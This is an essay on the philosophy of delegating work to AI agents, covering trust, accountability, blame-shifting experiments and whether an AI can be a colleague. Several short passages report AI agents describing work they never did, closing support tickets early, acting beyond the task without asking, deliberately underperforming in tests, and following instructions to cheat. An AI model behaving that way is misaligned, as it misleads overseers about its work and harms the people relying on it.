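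The example does show that people, unlike tools, can respond to being trusted. The teenager can notice that his parents have taken a chance on him, and this may change how he drives. Similarly, a trainee may become a better reviewer because her manager gave her an important contract. The manager can't improve an AI agent by showing faith in it.

### Responsibility, responsiveness and commitment

Later accounts replaced goodwill with other conditions that tools also seem to lack. Holton (1994) proposed that trusting someone means relying on them from what he called the participant stance, the attitude we take towards people we regard as responsible for their actions. In trust, this stance includes a readiness to feel betrayed. His central example is the trust fall, in which you let yourself drop into other people's arms. A net might catch you just as well, but it would make no sense to hold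 it responsible if it tore.

Katherine Hawley objected that the participant stance isn't enough for trust. Her partner might regard her as a responsible person and come to rely on her to make dinner every night, although she has never agreed to this and would not want him to trust her to do it. If she stopped cooking, he would have no reason to feel betrayed.

On Jones's later account (2012), a trustworthy person treats the fact that you are counting on her as a reason to do what you need. For example, if the manager tells the reviewer that the board meets at four and will rely on her note, the reviewer works through lunch to finish it. She may do so out of kindness or professional pride, as long as the manager's dependence matters to her. To show why this is valuable, Jones used a thought experiment, which Nguyen describes in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. She imagined a world of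 rational, moral people who understand each other perfectly but never act because someone is counting on them. That world would be safe, but nobody could directly enlist anyone else's help with their own plans.

A hammer can't respond to dependence in this way. AI agents are a less clear case, because telling an agent that the board is relying on its review may change what it writes. The manager could test whether adding that sentence improves the reviews, but even if it did, she wouldn't know whether the agent had treated her dependence as a reason or whether those words tend to produce more careful text.

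Hawley's own account (2014) is based on commitments. Suppose your colleague is a bad judge of quantities and always brings too much lunch, and you have got used to eating her leftovers. You rely on her, but if she brings less one day, you have no grounds for complaint. Now suppose you regularly eat together. She describes what she plans to bring tomorrow, and you tell her how much you're looking forward to it. If she then forgets and you go hungry, you can reasonably expect an apology, because she took on a commitment even though she never made an explicit promise.

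On Hawley's account, trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Without a commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Motives don't matter on this account, so a reviewer who works carefully only for the money can be trustworthy. It therefore suits offices better than an account based on goodwill.

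On the usual understanding of commitments, a tool can't make one. An AI agent can produce the sentence "I will check every clause", but that doesn't show that it has committed itself to anything. However, Hawley allows that commitments can be implicit or unwelcome and that some come with a role, so someone might argue that the job of contract reviewer carries a commitment whether a person or a tool does it. Hawley's defenders could reply that a role creates commitments only for those who can understand its demands and answer for failing to meet them.

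Hawley's account has counterexamples too. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor in the water after his ship sank. The officers were relatively safe in lifeboats, so the sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. He felt betrayed when they saved the officers first, although they had done what they were committed to doing.

Bennett thinks Hawley was wrong to set motives aside. He imagines a friend who promises to meet him at the pub, forgets, and turns up only because she made the same promise to someone else in the group. She did what she had promised him, but this is no evidence that he can trust her. Bennett concludes that we trust people to act because of their commitments. His account is harder for a tool to satisfy than Hawley's, because the tool would have to be motivated by its commitment.

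### Trust as self-interest

Russell Hardin held that a trustworthy person takes your interests into account because she wants her relationship with you to continue. For example, a supplier may consider your interests because she hopes for repeat orders.

Critics say this describes only reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He has a strong interest in maintaining the relationship and serves most of their interests, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

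This is a good objection to Hardin's account of trust, but it also creates a problem for people who think that delegation needs trust. A lot of business depends on suppliers wanting repeat orders. If counting on that motive is mere reliance, firms already delegate a great deal of important work without trust, often successfully. People who think delegation needs trust must therefore explain which work requires more than reliance.

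### The case against "trustworthy AI"

Mark Ryan applied the distinction between trust and reliance to AI in 2020. He argued that AI systems can't have goodwill because they have no emotions, and can't meet the moral expectations involved in trust because they can't be responsible for what they do. On a third account, trusting something means predicting that it will perform well. AI systems can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan thinks this is only reliance. He concluded that people who say they trust AI are misplacing their trust. He worried that talk of trusting AI could mislead people about what it can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies that make it.

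If Ryan is right, firms and governments should stop describing AI systems as trustworthy and instead say how reliable they are. When a vendor calls its contract agent reliable, a buyer naturally asks at which tasks, how often and under what conditions. Questions about honesty and care would then be about the people who tested the agent and decided it was ready to sell.

Whether talk of trust shifts responsibility away from companies is an empirical question. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues with the AI "team member" offers only limited support for the idea that it does, because they did not test the word "trustworthy".

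Ryan's proposal also makes it harder to talk about distrust. On Hawley's definition, you can distrust only something that has a commitment, so if a tool can't have commitments, all you can do is decline to rely on it. But someone whose benefit claim must go through software can't decline to rely on it, even if she expects mistakes and checks every letter it produces. Ryan could say that she really distrusts the agency that uses the software. Sometimes that will be true, but she might think well of the agency and still be suspicious of its software.

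### Trusting a rope

Nguyen argues that philosophers have overlooked a kind of trust that doesn't require the trusted thing to be an agent. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without questioning whether it will do its job.

He gives the example of someone learning to climb. She knows that modern ropes don't break in normal use, and halfway up the wall her life already depends on hers, but she keeps worrying about it. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has beginners jump repeatedly from just above their last anchor point until falling becomes boring. The climber relied on the rope from the start, but she comes to trust it when she can stop thinking about it and concentrate on the climb.

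Nguyen says that trusting X to do P means having an attitude of not questioning that X will do P. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that X will do P and to resist reopening the question. Both dispositions come in degrees, and strong enough evidence can overcome them. People can have good reasons for adopting the attitude, and it is compatible with some doubt. For example, a researcher who studies the failures of human memory still trusts her own if she accepts without question what she remembers having for breakfast.

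Nguyen's best argument comes from his own experience. After another driver lost control and hit him head-on, he stopped trusting other drivers. He still relied on them as much as before and would, if asked, have given the same estimate of their goodwill and responsiveness, but he was now constantly suspicious. If trust were only reliance plus a belief about other people's motives, it would be hard to see what he had lost.

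Nguyen accepts betrayal as a sign of trust but argues that objects can produce something close to it. People say that their memory has betrayed them, or that the ground did in an earthquake. A collapsing bookshelf is annoying, but a sudden failure of a car's steering is much more disturbing. He thinks this is because we have made the steering part of how we act, almost as if it were part of our own body.

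Nguyen doesn't claim that objects deserve moral criticism, so a defender of the person-only view can accept most of what he says. A driver may be shocked when the steering fails, but the car has not wronged her. Joanne wronged Sally even though no harm followed, whereas a climber whose rope holds has no grounds for complaint. Nguyen says he is describing one form of trust alongside the kind we have in people, and this seems the best way to understand the disagreement. Still, only some of the things we trust in his sense can wrong us.

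Other philosophers base a middle position on what a tool is for. A smoke alarm ought to go off when there is smoke, and one that doesn't is defective even if everyone expected it to fail. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come with its function. Philip Nickel argues similarly that a doctor can trust an AI diagnostic system by giving it discretion and expecting it to serve its purpose, while any moral blame for a failure goes to its designers. On such views, the benefit claimant can distrust the software because she thinks it won't do what it is for.

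The appeal to function works best for tools with a settled purpose. A general AI agent might write a poem and then review a contract. If its maker sells it as a drafting aid and the manager uses it to approve contracts, the two may disagree about whether missing a clause counts as a failure of function.

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò (2020) propose a less demanding idea, simple trust. Someone has simple trust in a thing when they are willing to rely on it without seeking further information about its ability to do the job. On this account, as on Nguyen's, people trust something when they stop checking it. A manager who reads the agent's first fifty reviews carefully and then forwards later ones unopened has come to trust it in this sense.

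The manager may keep trusting the AI agent after her evidence for trusting it no longer applies. Nguyen points out that Google Search depends on components from many sources and that its workings can change without users knowing. An AI agent's vendor could likewise replace the underlying model without the manager knowing. She would continue to forward the reviews, although the fifty she had checked came from a different model.

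### The company behind the tool

Perhaps people who say they trust a tool really trust the company that made it. Kelsall observes that it would be absurd to accuse a broken-down car of betrayal, but reasonable to feel betrayed by the salesman who lied about it. Sanford Goldberg suggests something similar about designed objects in general, because we hold their designers to account when the objects fail.

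This can't be the whole explanation. As Nguyen points out, a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, and she can't learn that from the manufacturer's good intentions. He adds that the people who build machine learning systems often don't understand their inner workings. The vendor of a contract agent may be honest and still not know that the agent misreads one kind of renewal clause.

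Hawley also doubted that we can trust companies, rather than just rely on them. Bennett examines two of her arguments. One is that when we seem to resent an organisation, we really resent its members or wider social structures. The other is that believing an organisation differs from believing a person, because a person chooses her words and takes responsibility for their truth, whereas an organisation's statements come out of its internal procedures.

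Bennett has some sympathy with the first argument. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which killed 11 workers, many people were angry with BP. But some philosophers think that resenting a wrongdoer means demanding that it feel the pain it caused, and a company can't feel anything. The negligence behind the spill may not have involved a personal slight either. Bennett doesn't claim this settles the matter, but he thinks the burden of proof is on those who believe we can properly resent companies.

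Bennett nevertheless argues that we can trust organisations, not just rely on them. Someone might rely on drug companies to develop a vaccine quickly because the companies want the profit, yet not trust them. A corrupt politician might rely on his country's courts to be too incompetent to catch him, but that isn't trust. Bennett says that mere reliance needs only a prediction of what an organisation will do, while trust also requires confidence that it has the right commitments and can act on them. To have this confidence, we must suppose that the organisation can make commitments, carry them out and respond to reasons that others give it. Bennett thinks many organisations can do this, since they sign contracts, know their legal duties and sometimes change course when people argue with them.

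He also denies that trust in an organisation is always just trust in its members. You might remain confident in an institution after its staff have changed, or think that its staff are all decent people but that a dysfunctional bureaucracy will frustrate their efforts.

Bennett answers the argument about statements with the example of a factory that may be polluting a town's water. A resident can test the waste water herself, examine the evidence the company submitted to the regulator, or take the company at its word. Only the last requires her to trust what the company says, and it leaves her open to being misled in a way that testing the water does not.

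The manager can likewise run her contract agent on a hundred of her own contracts and check the results to learn how accurate it is without trusting the vendor. But she can't learn from this trial whether the vendor will warn her before it changes the model, admit to faults it finds later, or keep the firm's documents confidential. For these she has to consider the vendor's commitments and whether it can keep them. Even if Hawley is right and this is only reliance, she still needs evidence about the vendor as well as the agent.

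### What the dispute changes

For routine work whose results the manager can measure, the dispute makes little difference to whether she should delegate. If the agent catches more bad clauses than the colleague at the same total cost, the fact that it can't betray her is no reason to choose the colleague, because the capacity for betrayal doesn't help the firm avoid bad contracts.

The dispute matters more when the manager can't say in advance what the work will involve. If the colleague understands the firm's business and is committed to protecting it, the manager has some reason to expect her to respond sensibly to an odd, unforeseen request from a supplier. With the agent, the manager has to ask how well its record on ordinary contracts predicts what it will do with an unusual one. An expected-results theorist can treat the colleague's commitment as evidence about her chance of success,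 so this difference doesn't show that his view is mistaken. But the same score on a hundred familiar contracts can justify giving the colleague more freedom than the agent.

In some tasks, the relationship is part of what people want. A man who asks a friend to sit with his dying father wants more than someone to call the nurse, so a device that called the nurse more reliably would not replace the friend. This is rarely true of contract review, but it may be true of some work in care and counselling.

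Trust also affects how much a delegator can check without doing damage. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home, then secretly follows the car to make sure. The trust seems to have gone by then. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car doesn't damage trust in this way. A manager who rereads every line of an experienced colleague's work may offend that colleague, but she can inspect an agent's work as closely as she likes without causing offence.

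Applying checks to everyone can also make them less insulting to people. Kelsall describes a regulator that must use the same procedures for three organisations, although only one needs close supervision. The regulator can truthfully tell the other two that it trusts them. Similarly, a firm that requires a second reader for every contract isn't accusing any particular reviewer of carelessness.

The difference between the colleague and the agent is clearest after a failure. The manager can ask the colleague why she wrote "looks fine" without opening the contract. The manager may resent what the colleague did, accept her apology and eventually trust her again. The agent may produce the words of an apology, but they give the manager no reason to forgive it or expect better work. She needs to find out what went wrong, decide whether to keep using the agent, and ask the vendor whether it knew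 about the fault.

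## The view that a delegate must be able to answer for the work

The answerability view has a famous slogan, supposedly from an internal IBM training course in 1979. The slogan is that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision.

Its origin is poorly documented. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, Willison (2025) traced the image to a February 2017 tweet, whose writer said that it came from IBM training in 1979. Someone had apparently found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding a copy, but IBM's branch offices often produced material that nobody archived. The page may well be genuine, but the evidence is one person's word and a photograph, which isn't enough to establish what IBM's policy was.

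The slogan also depends on an unstated premise, that only someone who can be held accountable should make management decisions. The best case for this premise starts from equal skill, with the colleague and the AI agent each getting ninety out of a hundred contracts right. But the colleague reads every contract knowing that the manager may ask her about it, and that she could lose a promotion or her job over a bad answer. On this view, that knowledge is a large part of why the manager can let her work unsupervised.

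### What holding someone to account involves

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that "accountability" had become a vague word of praise for good government. He restricted the word to a relation in which an actor has to explain their conduct to a forum and face its questions, judgement and possibly consequences.

The colleague who returned a contract unread with the note "looks fine" is the actor, and the manager is the forum. She owes the manager an explanation of what she did and why it seemed reasonable, and a cheerful summary isn't enough. The manager can then ask whether she opened the file, decide whether rushing for a train was an acceptable excuse, and give her a warning or let the matter drop.

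Bovens argues that an actor is accountable only if it could face consequences, though the forum need not actually impose any. Without that possibility, the actor is only passing on information. Some scholars disagree and think that explanation and debate are enough. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" because a forum can also reward good conduct, and because ombudsmen often get people compensation without formal power to punish. Bad publicity can also be a consequence, as it was for Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who lost her reputation and career over allegations of nepotism.

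An AI agent seems to meet several of these conditions. The manager can ask why it passed a clause, then read and judge its justification. But it is hard to see what a duty to explain would mean for the agent, or what consequence it could face. Its explanations are also suspect, since agents sometimes describe work they never did.

The manager may still have more control over the agent than over the colleague. She can restrict which files it opens, rewrite its instructions and switch it off. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. Giving orders and setting rules are forms of control too, but he doesn't count them as accountability because nobody has to explain themselves. One contributor to a discussion on Masley's blog thinks control is all anyone should want. The contributor argues that we hold people accountable to change bad behaviour or stop the culprit from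 continuing, and that training an AI system already does this.

That is a good argument if changing behaviour is the only purpose. But a manager can control only what she has thought of, and she delegates partly to avoid thinking of everything. A colleague who expects questions will consider what the manager might ask about a strange clause, even if no instruction mentions it. The colleague may also answer to people other than the manager. A lawyer's professional body, for example, can discipline her for backdating a signature even if the manager told her to.

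### Resentment and the demand for reasons

The philosopher P. F. Strawson gave a different reason for caring about accountability in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt. But you would resent only the contemptuous person, because resentment is a response to ill will or indifference. Holton took his participant stance from this essay.

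Strawson described two ways resentment can be inappropriate. An excuse, such as "he was pushed", shows that a particular act involved no ill will, but we still regard the person as responsible for what he does in general. A small child or someone with a severe delusion is exempt more generally. We tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward such people, seeing them as cases to manage, treat or train.

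People ordinarily take the objective attitude to tools. On Strawson's picture, retraining a faulty AI system is therefore a sensible response, but it doesn't replace everything people do when they hold each other responsible. Suppose the manager lets the agent decide which suppliers to drop, and a small firm loses its biggest customer because the agent misread a delivery record. The firm's owner wants compensation, but he may also want somebody to admit that the decision was careless. Telling him that the error rate is only 2%, or that the next version will be better, doesn't give him that admission.

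David Shoemaker (2011) argued that "responsible" covers three things. An action is *attributable* to someone if it expresses what she cares about, so that others can admire or despise her for it. She is *answerable* for it if it reflects her judgement about reasons, so that it makes sense to ask why she did that and not something else. She is *accountable* for it if others can properly resent or sanction her for ignoring a demand they were entitled to make. This sense of "accountable" is narrower than Bovens's, because it concerns what kind of being someone is as well as their place in an organisation.

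Shoemaker thought that these could occur separately. A mother may still love a son who has treated her terribly, although she thinks she has every reason to stop. Her love is attributable to her, but it is a mistake to ask for the judgement behind it. A psychopath may be able to give his reasons for cheating a business partner but be unable to appreciate the partner's demand for better treatment. Shoemaker considered such a person answerable but not accountable.

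The distinction helps with AI agents because the answerability view has a weaker and a stronger version. Suppose engineers built an agent whose stated reasons reliably matched what produced its verdicts. The manager could then ask why it passed clause 14, find the mistaken assumption and correct it. This would give her much of what she wants from an answer, even if nobody could sensibly resent the agent. If she also wants the delegate to grasp that it has wronged someone, better explanations won't be enough. The IBM slogan seems to rely on this stronger version, since its author in 1979 was presumably not concerned about poor record-keeping.

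### What the delegate stands to lose

Economists can explain accountability through incentives, without appealing to resentment. In "Moral Hazard and Observability" (1979), Bengt Holmström analysed a delegator who can see the result of the work but not the effort behind it, and so can't tell whether a bad result came from laziness or bad luck. The delegator links pay to results to give the delegate a reason to work hard when nobody is looking.

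Suppose that reading a contract properly costs the reviewer a free evening, which she values at £200. If she reads it properly, she has a 5% chance of missing a dangerous clause. If she cuts corners, the chance is 25%. Let P be what a miss costs her, whether in lost bonus, reputation or future wages. Reading properly is worth it to her when

0.25P − 0.05P > £200,

which means that P must be above £1,000. In general, if k is the cost of taking care, and s and r are the chances of a miss without and with care, then P must exceed k/(s − r).

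This works, but a careful reviewer facing a £1,000 penalty still loses an average of £50 per contract through no fault of her own. If she dislikes risk, she will want more than £50 in extra pay to accept the arrangement. In Holmström's model, the delegator balances this expense against the need to make the delegate bear enough of the loss to take care.

Better information about effort reduces the expense. Suppose the firm's computers record whether a reviewer opened the file, careful reviewers always open it, and reviewers who cut corners leave it unopened half the time. The firm could then penalise unopened files instead of missed clauses. A penalty just above £400 would be enough, since 0.5 × £400 = £200, and a careful reviewer would never pay it. Holmström showed that any signal is useful if it adds information about effort to what the result already shows. The explanations and questions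 in Bovens's account can provide such a signal, since a reviewer who can discuss clause 14 in detail has probably read it.

The mechanism fails when the delegate has too little to lose. In "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), Steven Shavell analysed how people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause may take too little care, because they can't lose more than they own. Suppose the reviewer is leaving next week and the most the firm can withhold is a £600 bonus. Cutting corners then adds only 0.2 × £600 = £120 to her expected loss, while a free evening is worth £200 to her. She will probably take the evening off, even if the missed clause could cost the firm £1 million.

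An AI agent is the extreme case, since it has no bonus, reputation or next job to care about losing. Its vendor does have something to lose, but may also face a version of the reviewer's problem. The vendor pays for computing, so it could save money by making the agent do less work on each contract if customers wouldn't notice. Even if the tool itself has no free time to gain by doing less, the principal-agent model still applies to the people behind it.

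### When having to answer improves judgement

In the model, a person who will have to answer for her work takes more care. Real people also try to please the boss and defend their earlier mistakes. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the experiments to examine when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. He said people become more self-critical when they expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know what the audience thinks, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

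If you know what your audience wants to hear, the easiest thing is to say it. If you have already committed yourself to a view, you look for arguments to defend it. If neither applies, you have to consider what a critic might say, and so may notice a weak point yourself.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list both good and bad effects of accountability found in experiments. In some studies it made people's confidence more realistic and led them to take contrary evidence more seriously. In others it made them more defensive, more willing to keep investing in failing projects, and more easily distracted by irrelevant information. It has also made people avoid risk fairly indiscriminately.

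The manager can easily lose the benefit of holding the reviewer accountable. If she says "I'm keen to sign this one, but do have a look", the reviewer knows which answer she wants. If she asks no questions until a contract turns out to be bad, the reviewer will probably defend the original review. She would do better to tell the reviewer beforehand that she will ask about the reasoning, and to keep her own opinion to herself.

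It also matters whether the manager judges the reasoning or the result. According to Tetlock and Mellers, people who must answer for results may follow the crowd for safety or manipulate the score. The food company H. J. Heinz once paid bonuses to division managers only if earnings had risen since the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying for services before receiving them, at a cost to the company as a whole. The AI agent that marked support tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed a fix did much the same. But judging people by their procedures can fail too, because they may put their effort into looking rigorous.

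### Handing over the blame

A person who can answer for the work can also take the blame for it, which gives delegators a less respectable reason to prefer people. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich. In each group of four, one player, A, could divide 20 points fairly, with five for everyone, or unfairly, with nine each for A and another player, B, and one each for two receivers. In the main version, A could also leave the choice to B, who gained as much as A from the unfair division.

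One randomly chosen receiver could then give up one point to take up to seven points from the others. When A had chosen the unfair division directly, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A had delegated and B had chosen the unfair division, they took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Delegation was also the most profitable option for A. When receivers could punish, 56% of A players delegated, compared with 17% in a version without punishment.

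In another version, A could delegate to a computerised die, which had a known 40% chance of producing the unfair division. Receivers took 4.64 points from A when A chose that division directly, but 2.98 when the die produced it. So delegating to the die reduced A's punishment, though by less than delegating to a person did.

When A could delegate to a person, receivers took about five points from A and B together whether A or B chose the unfair division (5.02 and 5.27), so delegation mostly moved the punishment from A to B. When A could delegate to a die, the total fell by about a quarter, from 4.99 when A chose the unfair division to 3.66 when the die did. People who hold the answerability view warn about this kind of loss. But a die is a poor model of an AI agent, and a point was worth only three Swiss francs, so the size of the effect may be quite different in an office.

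Delegation doesn't always shift blame so easily. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced a division of money. When it was possible to shift blame, receivers punished both of them more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair division than if the decision maker did. Receivers can see the use of a spokesperson as a further offence.

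Delegating to AI can also make people less honest. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2025) describes 13 studies by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues with more than 8,000 participants. Participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Of those who reported it themselves, 95% were honest. That share fell to about 75% when participants gave a machine explicit rules for what to report, and to about half when they chose the data to train it. When they only set a goal, on a scale from maximising accuracy to maximising profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

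These figures compare delegating to a machine with doing the task oneself, so part of the effect might come from delegating to anyone. When the researchers asked participants to write instructions for both a human and an AI model, they found only some evidence that people intended more dishonesty with the AI. Delegating to software can also make people behave better. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), it made them more cooperative in a game where a group risks a shared loss unless its members contribute enough.

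The difference was much clearer in how the delegates responded. When told to cheat as much as possible on the die-roll task, 42% of the human delegates complied, compared with 93% for the AI model GPT-4. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Other models of that generation behaved similarly. The best remedy was an instruction that specifically forbade cheating in the task. Newer models may refuse more often, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest.

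Defenders of answerability can use this result, because a delegate who may refuse protects other people from the delegator. But the human delegates could earn a bonus by carrying out the instructions as intended, so fear of punishment probably doesn't explain why so many refused. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development suggests that people bear a moral cost when they cheat, and that machines don't, or not in the same way. If so, conscience produced the refusals that the answerability view would attribute to accountability. An AI system that reliably refused dishonest requests would provide the same protection even if it had nothing to lose.

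### Mistakes that sanctions can't prevent

Suppose that the colleague cut corners in four of her ten bad reviews and didn't understand German law in the other six. Even if the prospect of an unpleasant meeting with her manager made her perfectly careful, she would still get only 94 of the 100 right, because a warning wouldn't teach her German law by Thursday.

Accountability may help indirectly. The reviewer might take a course, or say that someone else should read the German contracts. The manager might replace her with a reviewer who knows the subject. A reviewer who must defend her opinion also has a reason to admit where her knowledge stops, which fits the finding that accountability can make confidence more realistic. She would make just as many mistakes on the German contracts, but the manager would know which contracts to send to someone else.

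Some mistakes remain even when the reviewer is careful and skilled. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of intelligence analysts who must judge which countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons. For some countries the evidence looks the same whether or not they are developing weapons, so pressure on the analysts can change which errors they make but can't prevent errors.

The same would happen with twenty ambiguously worded contracts if ten were dangerous and nobody could tell which. A reviewer who passes them all misses the ten dangerous ones. If the manager then punishes every miss, the reviewer will flag all twenty, and the firm will waste time on ten harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if a miss is very expensive, but the reviewer is no better at telling the contracts apart.

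In many of the AI failures that Mittal and colleagues collected, agents acted outside the task, took serious steps without asking, or reported work they had not done. If an employee did these things, we would usually suspect carelessness or dishonesty, and the prospect of having to answer for them might well have stopped her. So accountability would be most useful against these failures, but an AI agent has nothing to fear from being held accountable. The firm has to use control instead, for example by requiring permission before the agent deletes anything or by comparing its report with a log of what it did.

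Other agent failures are more like the colleague's trouble with German law. If a model can't follow a long chain of definitions, holding it accountable wouldn't help, even if that were possible. A manager who rejects the agent because it can't be punished should therefore check what kind of mistakes it makes. If they all come from a lack of skill, a human reviewer's fear of losing her job gives her no direct advantage over the agent on those contracts.

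### A tool with no reason to cut corners

An expected-results theorist can argue that sanctions exist to deal with a human weakness, since people get tired and want to do other things. In the formula above, P has to exceed k/(s − r), where k is what the delegate gives up by taking care. If a tool such as a pocket calculator gives up nothing, k is zero and there is no temptation for a penalty to offset. On this argument, accountability is a remedy for a human weakness, and the IBM slogan is wrong to treat it as a sign that a delegate can be trusted.

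This reply is strong for the calculator but weaker for an AI agent, which can behave as though k were above zero. An agent that closes support tickets early has cut a corner even if it has no desire for leisure, and so has a model that deliberately underperforms in a test. The tool has to be reliable enough that such behaviour is rare or harmless, and the manager needs evidence of this from work like her own. She also needs someone to answer for the evidence, because a vendor with little to lose may be careless about its tests.

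Even if the agent passed every test, the supplier that lost its biggest customer could still ask for reasons. An expected-results theorist might say a fair appeal process and compensation would meet the supplier's legitimate interests. A follower of Strawson will think the supplier's owner is also entitled to an answer from a person who can recognise that the decision wronged him. This is partly a disagreement about what people owe each other, so a lower error rate can't settle it, though it would mean fewer people had a complaint.

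The slogan's conclusion that a computer mustn't decide doesn't follow from its premise that a computer can't be held accountable, because a firm could let the agent decide and make a named manager answer for the decisions. Whether that also closes the supposed responsibility gap is a separate question. The arrangement provides accountability in Bovens's sense only if the manager can explain and justify what happened. If she approves sixty of the agent's reviews a day without opening them, the firm can dismiss her when one goes wrong, but she won't be able to tell the board why the agent passed clause 14.

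## The view that an AI system can be a colleague

Defenders of the colleague view think that the trust and answerability views require more of a delegate than people usually expect of each other at work.

Nyholm and Smids (2020) defended this view for robots in *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?* They took the question seriously partly because some people already treat robots as colleagues and may be mistaken to do so. Soldiers, for example, have given "fallen" military robots funerals and medals of honour. Good colleagues also help to make work meaningful, so the answer matters to people who work with robots.

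The ethicist Pär Segerdahl summarises Nyholm and Smids's criteria for a good colleague on The Ethics Blog (2020). A good colleague works well with others towards shared goals, helps to keep work pleasant, treats people respectfully and supports them when they need it. She learns and develops with the others, turns up consistently and is reliable. She adapts to how people are doing, shares their work-related values, and may socialise a little. Nyholm and Smids did not mean the list to be complete.

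Almost everything on Nyholm and Smids's list of criteria for a good colleague is behaviour other people can observe, so they think robots can meet many of them. They also compare colleagues with friends and lovers. If a woman discovered her husband had never felt anything for her, she would think the marriage a sham, even if he had never forgotten an anniversary. If she discovered the same about the co-worker who handles her expenses, who had always been prompt and polite, she might be a little hurt but could still call him a good colleague. Nyholm and Smids conclude that being a good colleague is easier for a robot than being a good friend, because we care less about our colleagues' inner lives.

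AI agents now chat pleasantly with ease, which was a challenge for the robots of 2020. But they are weaker on other items on the list, such as reliability and learning with others. Betzler and Löschke likewise conclude that someone has to be proficient at their work to count as a good colleague. An agent that misses clauses unpredictably could therefore fail as a colleague because of its behaviour, whatever one thinks about its inner life.

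Segerdahl accepts that professional life often involves playing a role. He worries instead about what will happen once such performances are so common that people forget they are performances. His example is a grocery store in his city, whose slogan was "we care", that advertised for staff who "like people". The manager put those last two words in quotation marks himself. He wanted employees who would greet customers warmly, and didn't much mind what they felt.

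### Goods that need another person

In *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, Bieber and Unruh (2025) identify six benefits that individuals get from working together and ask how far an AI system could provide them. Colleagues show solidarity by helping each other and taking on each other's aims, and they give each other recognition for work whose difficulty they understand. Colleagues who become friends also support each other emotionally and appreciate each other as particular people. Those who collaborate closely have the experience of going through something together and, if it goes well, a shared achievement.

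The AI systems Bieber and Unruh have in mind lack an inner life, equal moral and political standing, and autonomy in a strong sense, since an agent can't decide to change career. They don't immediately conclude that such systems are useless as colleagues, so they consider the benefits separately.

Solidarity often involves a sacrifice. If the contract reviewer stays late to help the manager prepare for a board meeting, she gives up her evening. An AI agent can provide the same help, but it has no plans to give up. Recognition poses a similar problem for AI. When an experienced lawyer says you handled a horrible negotiation well, her praise means something because she has been through such negotiations herself. An AI system could work out statistically that your result was unusual and say so in encouraging words. Bieber and Unruh accept that this may be helpful and even comforting, but don't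 think it is recognition in the full sense.

The philosopher John Danaher would object that behaviour is all we observe in our human friends too. On his view, people have an authentic friendship if they consistently act like friends. Bieber and Unruh reply with *The Truman Show*, a film whose hero discovers that everyone he knows is an actor. He has good reason to be angry, however well they played their parts, because people want their friends to take a real interest in them. The example is persuasive about friends but less so about a colleague who handles expenses, and Nyholm and Smids could say that it supports their contrast between friends and colleagues.

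An AI system comes closest to being a colleague in shared achievement. A firm with an agent may be able to review every contract in a merger over a weekend, which its staff could not have done alone, and learning to work with the agent can itself be an accomplishment. The feeling of being in it together is harder to get from an AI system. Bieber and Unruh concede that if the impression of shared feeling were enough, whether an AI system could provide it would be an empirical question, and they cite research in which people found work with other humans more meaningful and motivating.

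Nyholm has since moved some way towards his critics. Bieber and Unruh report that he argued in 2023 that robots can't show solidarity, and suggested in 2024 that they may be good colleagues only to a limited degree. Bieber and Unruh accept that colleagues can be good to different degrees, but they think human colleagues fall short because of their particular abilities and moods, whereas AI systems face fixed limits. They expect even a future AI system with feelings to fall short, because a being that might occupy several bodies at once would have too little in common with us. This argument is speculative, and they say themselves that sniffer dogs can offer some emotional support, even though dogs live very differently from us.

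### What the rest of the workforce loses

Some benefits of working together go to people outside the workplace. According to Bieber and Unruh, people who have to get along with colleagues they didn't choose become better at compromising and communicating, skills they need as citizens. Work also brings together people of different backgrounds and political views who might otherwise never meet.

They consider whether AI systems could teach these skills instead, perhaps by playing difficult characters and coaching workers through arguments. They say that even if the coaching worked, it would only be training for life among equals, while a dispute with a human colleague is already part of that life. Workers could get the same coaching in a classroom, so it wouldn't depend on the AI system being a colleague.

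In *AI Agents and Solidarity at Work*, published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Juri Viehoff gives the case of an engineer who has worked for years in a small group. Her company gradually replaces the others with AI agents, but nobody suffers for it, since some colleagues retire and the rest move to other posts. She keeps her pay, her job security and tasks she enjoys. Viehoff thinks she has still lost something. Nobody needs her contribution or shares her success in the way her colleagues did, and since an agent can't go on strike, she has nobody to join with if the company starts treating her badly.

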